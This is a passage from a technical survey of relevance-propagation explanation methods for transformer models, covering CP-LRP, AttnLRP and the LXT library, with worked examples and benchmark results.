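Here $d$ is the dimension of the keys. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without the division by $\sqrt{d}$, high-dimensional keys would produce scores so large that the softmax would have almost no gradient.

Suppose each embedding is a single number. Two tokens have the embeddings 4 and 2, which also serve as their values. A third token with embedding 1 supplies the query, and each score is 0.55 times the product of this embedding and the embedding of the token being scored. The scores are then 2.2 and 1.1, their exponentials are about 9 and 3, and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5.

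If the weights were fixed, this would be an ordinary linear layer, and LRP-0 would assign 3 to the first token and 0.5 to the second. But the weights depend on all three tokens, so changing the second token also changes the weight of the first. Bach and colleagues' formulas apply only to sums in which each term depends on a single input.

Applying LRP-0 to both factors of the product doesn't solve the problem, because each factor then receives the full relevance, as Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) proved for matrix products in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. In the example, the values receive 3.5 and the weights receive another 3.5, so the total doubles, as it did with 3 × 4.

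### Why layer normalisation cannot be merged

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) proposed layer normalisation in *Layer Normalization* as an alternative to batch normalisation that doesn't depend on the other examples in a batch. It computes the mean and variance over the activations of one layer for the current input:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}}.$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero and is unrelated to the ε-rule. A learned scale and shift follow, as in batch normalisation.

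Layer normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation from each input, both in training and at test time, instead of using stored statistics. If we ignore ε, the inputs (3, 1) and (6, 2) both give the output (1, −1), but after subtracting the mean, the first is divided by 1 and the second by 2. Because the divisor depends on the input, the division can't be merged into fixed weights. The learned scale and shift can be merged into the next linear layer.

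Gradient × input also breaks down here. Ba and colleagues showed that multiplying an input by a positive number leaves the result of layer normalisation unchanged. The slope of every output in that direction is therefore zero, and the sum of gradient × input is exactly this slope:

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i} = 0.$$

For the input (3, 1), the first output is 1, but gradient × input gives both inputs a share of zero, because with two inputs the first output is 1 whenever $x_1$ is the larger. If we hold the standard deviation constant at 1, the first output becomes $(x_1-x_2)/2$. Its slopes are 0.5 and −0.5, so the shares are 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to 1.

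### Early rules for translation models

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used LRP to find which attention heads a translation model needs. They studied the 48 heads of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the source sentence. They propagated relevance from the score of the predicted word back to the heads and stopped there, so they did not assign relevance to the input words.

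For products, they adopted a rule from a 2017 paper on translation models, which divides relevance between the factors in proportion to their values. For 3 × 4 = 12, the factors get 12 × 3/7 = 5.1 and 12 × 4/7 = 6.9. This conserves relevance but is hard to justify, since doubling either factor has the same effect on the product. The rule also fails when the factors sum to zero, as 3 and −3 do. The paper gives no rule for the softmax or for layer normalisation.

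LRP ranked a few heads in each layer far above the others. Many of these attended to the neighbouring word or to a word in a particular grammatical relation, and one head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. Voita and colleagues then trained the model to switch off as many heads as possible. On one English–Russian dataset, a model with only 10 of the 48 encoder heads scored within 0.15 points of the full model on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. The heads with recognisable functions were switched off last. This supports the ranking of heads, at least roughly, but does not test the relevance LRP assigns to individual words.

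Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) took the propagation down to the words in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*. They wanted to know how much of each prediction came from the source sentence and how much from the words the model had already translated. For the softmax, layer normalisation and skip connections, they used a Taylor expansion around zero:

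$$z_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}f_j(0) + x_i\,\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs. The slopes come from the actual input, as in Binder and colleagues' rule for local renormalisation. The z+-rule then divides the relevance among the inputs with positive terms. They described all other operations in attention as linear, although the product of weights and values is linear only when one of them is held fixed.

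In the attention example, the first weight of 0.75 has the terms 0.66 and 0.04, so the first score receives 94% of the weight's relevance and the second receives 6%. The terms sum to 0.71, which is a reasonable approximation of the weight.

The expansion works much less well for layer normalisation. Without the learned shift, the function is zero at zero, so the terms are the same as those of gradient × input and sum to zero. For the input (3, 1, 2), the first output is 1.22 and its terms are 0.61, 0.20 and −0.82. The z+-rule gives 75% of the relevance to the first input, 25% to the second and none to the third, conserving relevance only because it discards the negative term. For the input (3, 1), both terms are zero, so the rule would have to divide by zero.

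Voita and colleagues found that models trained on more data relied more on the source sentence. When they replaced the translation so far with unrelated text, the source's share fell sharply, even when the replacement was a single word. The share fell less in a model trained with a method known to reduce made-up translations. These results are plausible, but the paper has no faithfulness test. Voita and colleagues chose to ignore negative contributions after looking at heatmaps, because giving negative and positive contributions equal weight produced no reasonable pattern.

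### Rescaled shares and attention gradients

Chefer and colleagues allowed both factors of a product to receive relevance and then rescaled the results. Let $u$ and $v$ be the two arrays that an operation combines, let $U$ and $V$ be the total relevance each receives under LRP-0, and let $R$ be the total that arrived. The corrected relevance of an entry in $u$ is

$$\bar R_i^{u} = R_i^{u}\,\frac{|U|}{|U|+|V|}\,\frac{R}{U},$$

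and the formula for $v$ is analogous. At a product, $U$ and $V$ both equal $R$, so each factor gets half. In the attention example, the values receive 1.75 and the weights 1.75.

The same formula is meant to limit the large shares at skip connections. For a single neuron with 5 on the skip path and −4.9 on the main path, it changes the shares from 50 and −49 to 0.51 and 0.49, the same as a split by absolute values. But the formula uses totals over whole arrays, so individual entries can stay large.

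Suppose a second neuron has −4.7 on the skip path and 4.8 on the main path, and each neuron receives a relevance of 1. The uncorrected shares are 50 and −47 on the skip path and −49 and 48 on the main path. After rescaling, they are 25 and −23.5 on the skip path and 24.5 and −24 on the main path. The totals are now 1.5 and 0.5, but the entries are still about 25 times the relevance each neuron received. The signs on the main path have flipped because its original total was negative.

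Chefer and colleagues didn't use the relevance of the input as their final explanation. Instead, they took the relevance $R^{(b)}$ of the attention weights in each block $b$, multiplied it by the gradient $\nabla A^{(b)}$ of the class score with respect to those weights, discarded negative values and averaged over the heads. They then multiplied the resulting matrices together:

$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \operatorname{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^+, \qquad C = \bar A^{(1)}\bar A^{(2)}\cdots \bar A^{(B)}.$$

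Here ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connections. The explanation is the row of $C$ for the classification token, an extra token used to produce the model's answer. Because the method discards negative values, it can't show evidence against a class, and its results don't add up to the score.

In Towhee, a machine-learning library with a version of this code, the softmax and layer normalisation inherit the same default rule as ReLU and dropout. This rule presumably passes relevance on unchanged.

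Chefer and colleagues ran their main test on ViT-Base, an image transformer, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. They also compared the heatmaps with object outlines on 4,276 images.

| Method | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Pixels correctly assigned to object or background |
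|---|---|---|---|
| LRP down to the pixels | 41.94 | 43.49 | 51.09% |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 64.44% |
| Attention weights, last block | 23.99 | 45.55 | 67.84% |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 73.54% |
| LRP down to the last attention weights | 19.64 | 50.49 | 76.31% |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.03 | 54.16 | 79.70% |
| The same, last block only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 78.32% |
| The same, attention weights in place of their gradients | 18.23 | 52.88 | 77.66% |

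Rollout multiplies the attention matrices of all blocks and uses no gradients or relevance. It came fairly close to the full method in both removal tests. LRP without the corrections did very badly when relevance was propagated all the way to the pixels, and its heatmaps barely changed when Chefer and colleagues computed them for a different class.

The experiment is weak evidence for the rescaling formula, because every variant includes it. Chefer and colleagues attributed most of the advantage to combining relevance with attention gradients. Stopping at the attention weights may also have helped, since the version of LRP that stopped there did far better than the one that continued to the pixels.

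### Where gradient × input loses and gains relevance

Ali and colleagues took a more systematic approach. They treated gradient × input as a propagation rule and calculated, for each component of a transformer, whether the relevance going in equals the relevance coming out. For attention, they let the keys and values come from a sequence $x$ and the queries from a sequence $x'$, which may be the same. They left out the matrix that produces the values because LRP can treat it as a separate linear layer. Ali and colleagues' first proposition is

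$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j},\,x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

The covariance measures whether tokens with higher scores also have larger embeddings, with each token counted according to its attention weight. It is rarely zero, because the scores are computed from the same embeddings. The proposition assumes that the scores and embeddings both average to zero, but the more general equation in the paper's appendix gives the same formula without this assumption, because a covariance only requires subtracting the mean from one of the two factors.

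The attention example shows where the factor of 2 comes from. Gradient × input assigns 3.5 to the values and 3.5 to the weights. Only 0.41 of the weights' 3.5 passes through the softmax to the scores, and this amount is the covariance. Each score is a product of a query and a key, so the query side and the key side both receive the full 0.41. The total is 3.5 + 0.41 + 0.41 = 4.32, which is 24% more than the output. The first token gets 3.82, the second 0.09 and the query token 0.41.

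When the covariance has the opposite sign, attention loses relevance instead. In a network with many heads, the explanation may therefore give some heads too much relevance and others too little.

The second proposition concerns layer normalisation:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i).$$

Ali and colleagues prove in two steps that layer normalisation does not conserve relevance. Subtracting the mean conserves relevance, because doubling the inputs doubles the centred values. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes nearly all the relevance. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 remains. Individual inputs can still receive large positive and negative values, but these nearly cancel.

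In the original transformer, layer normalisation follows each skip connection, so every route from the output to the input passes through it. The loss of relevance there therefore affects the skip paths as well as the attention and fully connected parts.

### Constant weights and the detaching trick

The solution is to treat the troublesome quantities as constants while calculating the explanation. With constant attention weights, a head is a linear layer with weights $p_{ij}$, and LRP-0 applies separately to each entry of the embeddings:

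$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k\,p_{kj}}\,R(y_j).$$

In the example, the two tokens receive 3 and 0.5, which sum to the output of 3.5. The same idea had already worked for the gates in LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences.

Layer normalisation also becomes linear if its standard deviation is constant. Its rule is

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - 1/N)}{x_j - \mathrm{E}[x]}\,R(y_j),$$

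where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation cancels out of the fraction. Ali and colleagues call $N$ the number of tokens, but transformers normally average over the entries of a single token's embedding. The algebra is the same in either case.

The table shows the shares for the first output of three inputs.

| Input | First output | Gradient × input | Constant standard deviation |
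|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1 | 0, 0 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| (3, 1, 2) | 1.22 | 0.61, 0.20, −0.82 | 2.45, −0.41, −0.82 |
| (103, 101) | 1 | 0, 0 | 51.5, −50.5 |

The last row shows a remaining weakness. Adding 100 to both inputs doesn't change the output, but it makes the shares much larger. They still sum to 1, so a conservation check wouldn't detect the problem. RMSNorm can't have this problem because it doesn't centre the inputs. When its scale is held constant, each input keeps the relevance of its own output.

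Nobody has to program these two rules. It is enough to detach the attention weights and the standard deviation, so that the backward pass treats them as constants, and then compute gradient × input as usual:

$$y_j = \sum_i x_i\,[\,p_{ij}\,]_{\text{const}}, \qquad y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\big[\sqrt{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\,\big]_{\text{const}}}.$$

Gradients still flow through the mean in layer normalisation. Like gradient × input, the method needs no stabilising constant and no special treatment of skip connections written with a plain +. It is slightly faster than gradient × input because it computes fewer gradients. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, an explanation took 0.012 seconds instead of 0.017. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

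### The separate effect of each rule

Ali and colleagues first checked conservation on two models, one trained on SST-2 and one on handwritten digits represented as graphs of image patches. With both rules, the total relevance was close to the output score. They attributed the remaining differences to biases. With gradient × input, the totals matched the score poorly, and for the digits they tended to fall as the score rose.

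They then ran two faithfulness tests on nine datasets. The activation test is an insertion test that measures the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. The pruning test removes the tokens with the smallest absolute relevance first and measures how far the output moves. For text, an "unknown" token replaces each missing one.

The table gives results for SST-2, the longer film reviews of IMDB, and BACE, where the model predicts whether a molecule blocks a certain enzyme. GAE is from *Generic Attention Model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, 2021), which extended the use of attention gradients to models that combine two types of input. Higher scores are better for activation, and lower scores are better for pruning.

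| Method | SST-2, activation | SST-2, pruning | IMDB, activation | IMDB, pruning | BACE, activation | BACE, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | .664 | 3.97 | .673 | 2.16 | .624 | 1.95 |
| Rollout | .713 | 2.43 | .738 | 1.04 | .653 | 1.77 |
| GAE | .821 | 2.26 | .872 | 1.63 | .675 | 1.66 |
| Gradient × input | .847 | 2.10 | .920 | 0.87 | .646 | 2.06 |
| Attention rule only | .855 | 2.02 | .911 | 0.77 | .645 | 2.08 |
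| Normalisation rule only | .907 | 1.78 | .935 | 0.69 | .702 | 1.65 |
| Both rules | .908 | 1.56 | .939 | 0.65 | .707 | 1.61 |

Most of the improvement came from the normalisation rule. Averaged over the nine datasets, it raised the activation score by 0.049, while the attention rule alone raised it by 0.009. The two together raised it by 0.055. On IMDB and BACE, the attention rule alone was slightly worse than gradient × input. But with the normalisation rule in place, adding the attention rule helped on every dataset in both tests. The largest relative gain was on SST-2, where the pruning score fell from 1.78 to 1.56.

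This order of importance fits the two propositions, since layer normalisation removes nearly all the net relevance, while attention in the example adds 24%. But poor conservation does not always mean a poor ranking. Gradient × input conserves relevance very badly, yet it beat GAE in the activation test on six of the nine datasets.

The models were small, with only two layers in those for molecules and digits, and the SST-2 model classified 81.3% of its test sentences correctly. The paper reports no error bars, so the smallest differences, such as .907 against .908, may be due to chance. The advantage of the normalisation rule is more convincing because it appeared on all nine datasets.

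Ali and colleagues also used the method to look for bias in DistilBERT, a compact language model trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. They applied it to the difference between the model's positive and negative scores and collected the relevance of all personal names. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. Common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed the result most strongly towards positive, while "chan" and "castro" were among the names that pushed it most strongly towards negative.

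### What constant attention weights leave out

The drawback of the attention rule is that queries and keys receive no relevance, so the explanation covers the information a head passes on but not why the head selected it. In the attention example, setting the query token to 0 would make both weights 0.5 and reduce the output from 3.5 to 3. The query token therefore adds 0.5 to the output, but its relevance is zero.

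In a real model, a query token can still receive relevance through the skip connection or through its own value. But if the current word causes a head to copy a name from earlier in the sentence, the name gets all the relevance from that head's output unless the head also copies from the current word. Ali and colleagues' tests may understate this problem because all their text datasets involve recognising sentiment, emotion or hate speech, where single words often carry much of the evidence. The omission later motivated rules that also send relevance through the softmax, although leaving the softmax out did better in one comparison with leave-one-out scores.

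Researchers have used the detaching trick not only to make heatmaps but also to search for circuits, the parts of a language model responsible for a particular behaviour. The standard test, activation patching, replaces one component's activation with its activation on a different prompt and measures the change in the output, which requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once by multiplying each difference in activation by a gradient. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaced this gradient with one from a model with detached attention weights and normalisation factors.

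Jafari and colleagues tested the method on sentences such as "Then, B and A went to the shop. B gave a book to", where the model has to name the recipient. For the outputs of the fully connected layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The two rules may not account for all of this increase, because Jafari and colleagues also changed how the gradient passes through the GELU activation function. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the same technique under the name "Freeze".

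## Propagating relevance through the softmax: AttnLRP and its software (2024–2026)

CP-LRP holds attention weights constant, so queries and keys get no relevance. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues argued that this leaves out part of the model's computation, which makes the explanation less faithful and prevents researchers from using it to study the query and key layers. Their method, also called AttnLRP, propagates relevance through both factors of every product and through the softmax.

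The AttnLRP paper compares its method with CP-LRP on LLaMA 2-7b, a language model from Meta. The prompt contained part of Wikipedia's article on Mount Everest and asked how high the 1922 expedition climbed. The text gave the height as 8,320 metres, and the model correctly continued "8," with "3". CP-LRP put much of the relevance on the marker that opens the prompt and also highlighted words such as "Context" and "attracts". AttnLRP put the most relevance on the digit that the model had to copy. A single heatmap can't settle which method is more faithful, because the model may have used some of the words that CP-LRP highlighted.

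### Rules for products, the softmax and normalisation

Achtibat and colleagues derived all their rules in the same way. They approximated each operation by a linear function plus a remainder:

$$f_j(x) = \sum_i J_{ji}\,x_i + \tilde b_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j \frac{J_{ji}\,x_i}{f_j(x)}\,R_j.$$

Here $J_{ji}$ is the derivative of output $j$ with respect to input $i$ at a chosen reference point, and $\tilde b_j$ is the remainder not captured by the linear terms. It acts like a bias and absorbs a share of the relevance. For a linear layer the formula is LRP-0, and adding a small ε to the denominator gives the ε-rule. For the other operations, one must choose the reference point and how to treat the remainder.

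For a product $ab$, the linear terms for $a$ and $b$ are both $ab$, leaving a remainder of $-ab$. Splitting this remainder equally reduces each term to $ab/2$, so each factor gets half the relevance. For 3 × 4 = 12, each gets 6. The Shapley value from game theory, which averages an input's contribution over all the orders in which inputs can be added, gives the same result. If both factors start at zero, the one added last contributes the whole product, and each is last in one of the two orders.

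An attention head's output is a sum of such products, $y_{jc} = \sum_i p_{ij} v_{ic}$, where $c$ numbers the entries of the value. The ε-rule first divides the relevance among the terms of the sum, and each term's share then splits equally between weight and value:

$$R(p_{ij}) = \sum_c \frac{p_{ij} v_{ic}}{2y_{jc}+\varepsilon}\,R_{jc}, \qquad R(v_{ic}) = \sum_j \frac{p_{ij} v_{ic}}{2y_{jc}+\varepsilon}\,R_{jc}.$$

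This rule conserves relevance apart from the small amount that ε absorbs. It also applies to the product of queries and keys, which gives the attention scores.

For the softmax, the reference point is the actual input. Let $x_i$ be the scores and $s_i$ the resulting weights. The slope of $s_j$ is $s_j(1-s_j)$ with respect to its own score and $-s_j s_i$ with respect to any other. Dividing by the output $s_j$ cancels one factor, which leaves

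$$R_i = x_i\Big(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i\sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Big).$$

The bracket is the relevance that weight $i$ received minus its proportional share of the total. A positive score gets positive relevance if its weight received more than that share. The remainder keeps its part of the relevance, unlike in the rule for products.

Normalisation layers divide each activation by a quantity $g(x)$, such as the standard deviation. Ali and colleagues had shown that if the slopes are taken at the actual input, the remainder absorbs nearly all the relevance, so Achtibat and colleagues took the slopes at zero instead. There, output $i$ depends only on input $i$, so each input keeps the relevance of its own output, which is called the identity rule. This has the same effect as holding the divisor constant, as CP-LRP does. The ε-rule still applies to the subtraction of the mean.

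This derivation is weaker evidence for the identity rule than the faithfulness tests. With a stabilising constant of $10^{-6}$ in the divisor, the slope at zero is 1,000. For an input of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the linear term is therefore 1,000, although the output is only about 1. The proof assigns the remainder, about −999, to the same input, so the identity rule follows however bad the approximation is.

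### Relevance through one head

In the earlier attention example, two tokens with embeddings 4 and 2 have attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and a third token with embedding 1 supplies the query. The output is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. If the output's relevance is also 3.5, AttnLRP proceeds as follows:

1. The ε-rule assigns 3 and 0.5 to the two terms. Half of each goes to the values, which get 1.5 and 0.25, and half to the weights, which get the same.
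2. The weights have a total relevance of 1.75. The scores are 2.2 and 1.1, so the first gets 2.2 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.75) = 0.41 and the second gets 1.1 × (0.25 − 0.25 × 1.75) = −0.21.
3. Each score is a product of a key and the query. The keys get 0.21 and −0.10, and the query gets the other halves, which add up to 0.10.

The table compares the totals with those of the other methods. The last row gives the drop in the output when a token's embedding is set to zero.

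| Method | First token | Second token | Query token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3.82 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 4.32 |
| CP-LRP | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.71 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.96 |
| Drop when set to zero | 2.00 | −0.10 | 0.50 | |

AttnLRP gives the query token only 5% of the total relevance. It ranks this token below the second one, although removing the query token has a larger effect. Gradient × input ranks the two correctly in this case. The query token's share under AttnLRP is small because its relevance passes through two products and is halved at each, while relevance for the values is halved only once.

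The total is also much lower than the output. The softmax received 1.75 and passed on 0.21, so its remainder absorbed 1.54, or 44% of the head's relevance.

### What happens to the missing relevance

Suppose we apply the softmax rule alone to the scores (1, 0), which give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. A relevance of 1 arrives at the first weight and none at the second. The first score gets 1 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.27, and the second gets zero because the score itself is zero. The other 0.73 is lost to the remainder.

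Adding the same number to both scores leaves the attention weights unchanged, but it changes how the rule divides the relevance:

| Scores | Attention weights | Relevance of the scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 0.73, 0.27 | 0, 0.27 | 0.27 |
| (1, 0) | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.27, 0 | 0.27 |
| (2, 1) | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.54, −0.27 | 0.27 |
| (11, 10) | 0.73, 0.27 | 2.96, −2.69 | 0.27 |

The sum stays the same because the bracketed terms in the softmax rule always add up to zero. Checking the sum would therefore miss the problem, as it did when a constant was added to the inputs of layer normalisation.

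The source of such a shift determines whether it affects the final explanation. A bias in the key layer adds the same amount to every score for a given query but also absorbs the difference in relevance, so the tokens' shares don't change. If the shift comes from a component shared by all the embeddings, the difference does reach the tokens. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) later made implementation invariance a central objection to AttnLRP.

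Achtibat and colleagues regard the missing 0.73 as preserved because part of a softmax's output doesn't come from its inputs. A softmax with $N$ inputs returns $1/N$ for each even when all the inputs are zero, so this part behaves like a bias. Bach and colleagues had already counted biases as extra neurons that can hold relevance. Products and RMSNorm return zero for zero inputs, so Achtibat and colleagues accept strict conservation for these operations.

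The argument covers only part of the remainder, which also includes the error of the linear approximation. For the scores (1, 0), the first weight is 0.73 and the linear terms account for 0.20 of it. The remainder is 0.53, close to the 0.5 that the softmax returns when both scores are zero. For the scores (10, 0), the first weight is almost exactly 1 and the linear terms account for only 0.0005, so the remainder is nearly 1, twice the 0.5 that the argument covers.

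The second case matters for heads that attend almost entirely to one token, such as a head that copies a name from earlier in the sentence. AttnLRP gives half of such a head's relevance to the value, and nearly all of the other half disappears in the softmax. The query and key still get almost nothing, so for these heads the rule does little to solve the problem that motivated it.

For the same reason, Achtibat and colleagues always start from the logit, the model's raw score for a word, and leave out the final softmax that turns logits into probabilities. That softmax would absorb all the relevance when the model is nearly certain of its answer. Inside attention, some relevance still flows because half of it goes to the values.

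In a whole model, the loss may be much smaller than in the example, because relevance can also travel along the skip connections. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), whose related method also linearises the softmax, reports that the implicit bias absorbs a small proportion of the relevance.

Forcing the softmax to conserve relevance causes worse problems. Dividing the remainder equally among the scores, or passing each weight's relevance straight to its own score, can assign relevance to a score of zero. The next rule then divides by that zero. In the Mount Everest example, both variants produced relevances of up to about $10^{15}$ and heatmaps that looked like random noise, whereas the relevances from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4. Leaving the remainder out of the denominator avoids this problem but can reverse the signs of the relevances.

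### Tests on language models

Achtibat and colleagues tested faithfulness on LLaMA 2-7b with 4,000 samples from each of two datasets. They trained a final layer to classify IMDB film reviews, and for Wikipedia, the model predicted the next word after 512 tokens. They replaced tokens with zero embeddings and measured the area between the two perturbation curves in logits.

The other two language models, Flan-T5-XL and Mixtral 8x7b, answered questions about a passage from SQuAD v2, a dataset in which the location of each answer is known. Flan-T5-XL has an encoder and a decoder. Mixtral 8x7b is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of several feed-forward networks. Achtibat and colleagues measured how often the most relevant token lay inside the answer, and how well the tokens with positive relevance overlapped with the answer. They concede that a model may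 also use other parts of the passage, so these scores indicate how plausible an explanation is more than how faithful it is.

The comparison methods included integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from an empty input, and AtMan, which suppresses one token at a time inside the attention layers. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Method | LLaMA 2, IMDB | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, top token | Mixtral, overlap | Flan-T5, top token | Flan-T5, overlap |
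|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| GAE | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

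AttnLRP had the best scores on LLaMA 2, and its lead was many times the standard error (0.05 on IMDB and 0.13 on Wikipedia). The results for question answering were closer. On Mixtral, AtMan's overlap with the answer was better than AttnLRP's. On Flan-T5, GAE found the answer as often as AttnLRP did, and CP-LRP was almost as good.

The softmax rule explains only part of AttnLRP's advantage over CP-LRP. LLaMA 2 and Mixtral have gated feed-forward networks, which multiply two sets of activations, and Mixtral's router contains another softmax. Ali and colleagues hadn't covered either component, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to them by treating the gates and routing weights as constants. They then replaced these rules with their own, one component at a time. The table gives the top-token score for the last two models.

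| Components with AttnLRP rules | LLaMA 2, IMDB | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CP-LRP) | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Attention and gates | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | |
| Attention, gates and router | | | 0.96 | |

The attention step accounts for about half of the gain on LLaMA 2 and a little less on Mixtral. The rest comes from splitting relevance at the gates and sending it through the router. The attention step combines the equal split at the products with the softmax rule, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

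AttnLRP also assigns relevance to every neuron. Achtibat and colleagues used this to find neurons in Phi-1.5, a small language model, that mattered for completing "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One neuron in layer 17 responded to sentences about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified one associated with sweets, the model's output placed ice bears in "the candy store". This shows that the neurons affect the output, although strongly amplifying a neuron could change the answer even if that neuron had played no part in the original one. These neurons are in the feed-forward layers, which CP-LRP can also reach. Achtibat and colleagues left the study of query and key layers, which only AttnLRP can explain, to future work.

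AttnLRP needs one forward and one backward pass, plus a second forward pass if the program saves memory by recomputing activations. Perturbation methods that remove tokens need one forward pass per token, but they use less memory. On four GPUs with 40 GB each, AttnLRP ran out of memory on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 before reaching the full context of 4,096 tokens, while a perturbation method could handle the full context.

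### Why vision transformers need the γ-rule

The ε-rule was sufficient for the linear layers of the language models, but it gave noisy heatmaps for vision transformers. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the noise to gradient shattering, in which a deep network's gradients vary erratically between similar inputs. They suspect that language models are less affected because text consists of discrete tokens.

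The γ-rule reduces the noise by making cancellation less severe. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 and contributions of 10 and −9, which sum to 1. The ε-rule passes down about 10 and −9. With γ = 0.25, the γ-rule counts the positive contribution as 12.5, so the sum becomes 3.5 and the rule passes down about 3.6 and −2.6. Vision transformers also have neurons with negative outputs, so Achtibat and colleagues used a version that gives extra weight to negative contributions when the neuron's output is negative.

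The best settings in their search were γ = 0.25 for the convolution that reads the image patches, γ = 0.05 for the linear layers outside attention, and the ε-rule for those inside it. They also replaced the usual softmax rule with a z+ version, which sends relevance only to scores with positive linear terms. The table gives the area between the perturbation curves for three sizes of vision transformer on ImageNet. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, ran the model on 2,000 altered versions of each image.

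| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAE | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule only | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| AttnLRP, ε-rule only | 2.79 | | |
| CP-LRP with γ-rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP with γ-rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

The γ-rule made far more difference than propagating relevance through the softmax. On ViT-B-16, it raised CP-LRP's score by 3.53, while AttnLRP scored only 0.13 higher than CP-LRP when both used the rule. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping propagation through the softmax in vision transformers when speed matters, because the z+ version takes a lot of computation.

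They chose the rules and γ values using the same kind of perturbation test that produced the final scores. They also tuned several of the rival methods, but left KernelSHAP and integrated gradients at their default settings. The same γ values worked best for all three models, which is encouraging, but other models may need different ones.

### Two versions of LXT

LXT, the library Achtibat and colleagues released with their method, contains two implementations. The explicit version, which they used in the original experiments, replaces PyTorch's functions with ones that give the same output but return relevance in the backward pass. LXT has replacements for linear layers, additions, products, matrix products, the softmax and RMSNorm. Users can write these into the model's code or, as LXT's *On-the-fly Modifications* explains, have the library insert them automatically.

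The second version is faster and builds on a proof by Arras, Puri and colleagues in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They showed that AttnLRP equals gradient × input on a model with a few modified gradients. The softmax needs no change, because its rule is already gradient × input. For a product, the program computes

$$ab = \tfrac12 ab + \big[\tfrac12 ab\big]_{\text{const}},$$

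which leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient. Activation functions use the ratio $g(z)/z$ in place of their slope, and normalisation layers treat the divisor as a constant. Linear layers and skip connections keep their ordinary gradients. Arras and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.8 to 2.0 times on BERT-base and 1.5 to 1.6 times on Llama-3.2-1B compared with the explicit version.

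LXT's *Quickstart* shows how to use the faster version with Hugging Face models. The user first calls `monkey_patch`, which modifies the model's classes at runtime, and then loads the weights. The user passes in token embeddings, because token IDs have no gradients, and starts the backward pass from the chosen logit. Multiplying each embedding by its gradient and summing the entries gives one relevance per token. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP rules for transformers ignore the information in a token's position.

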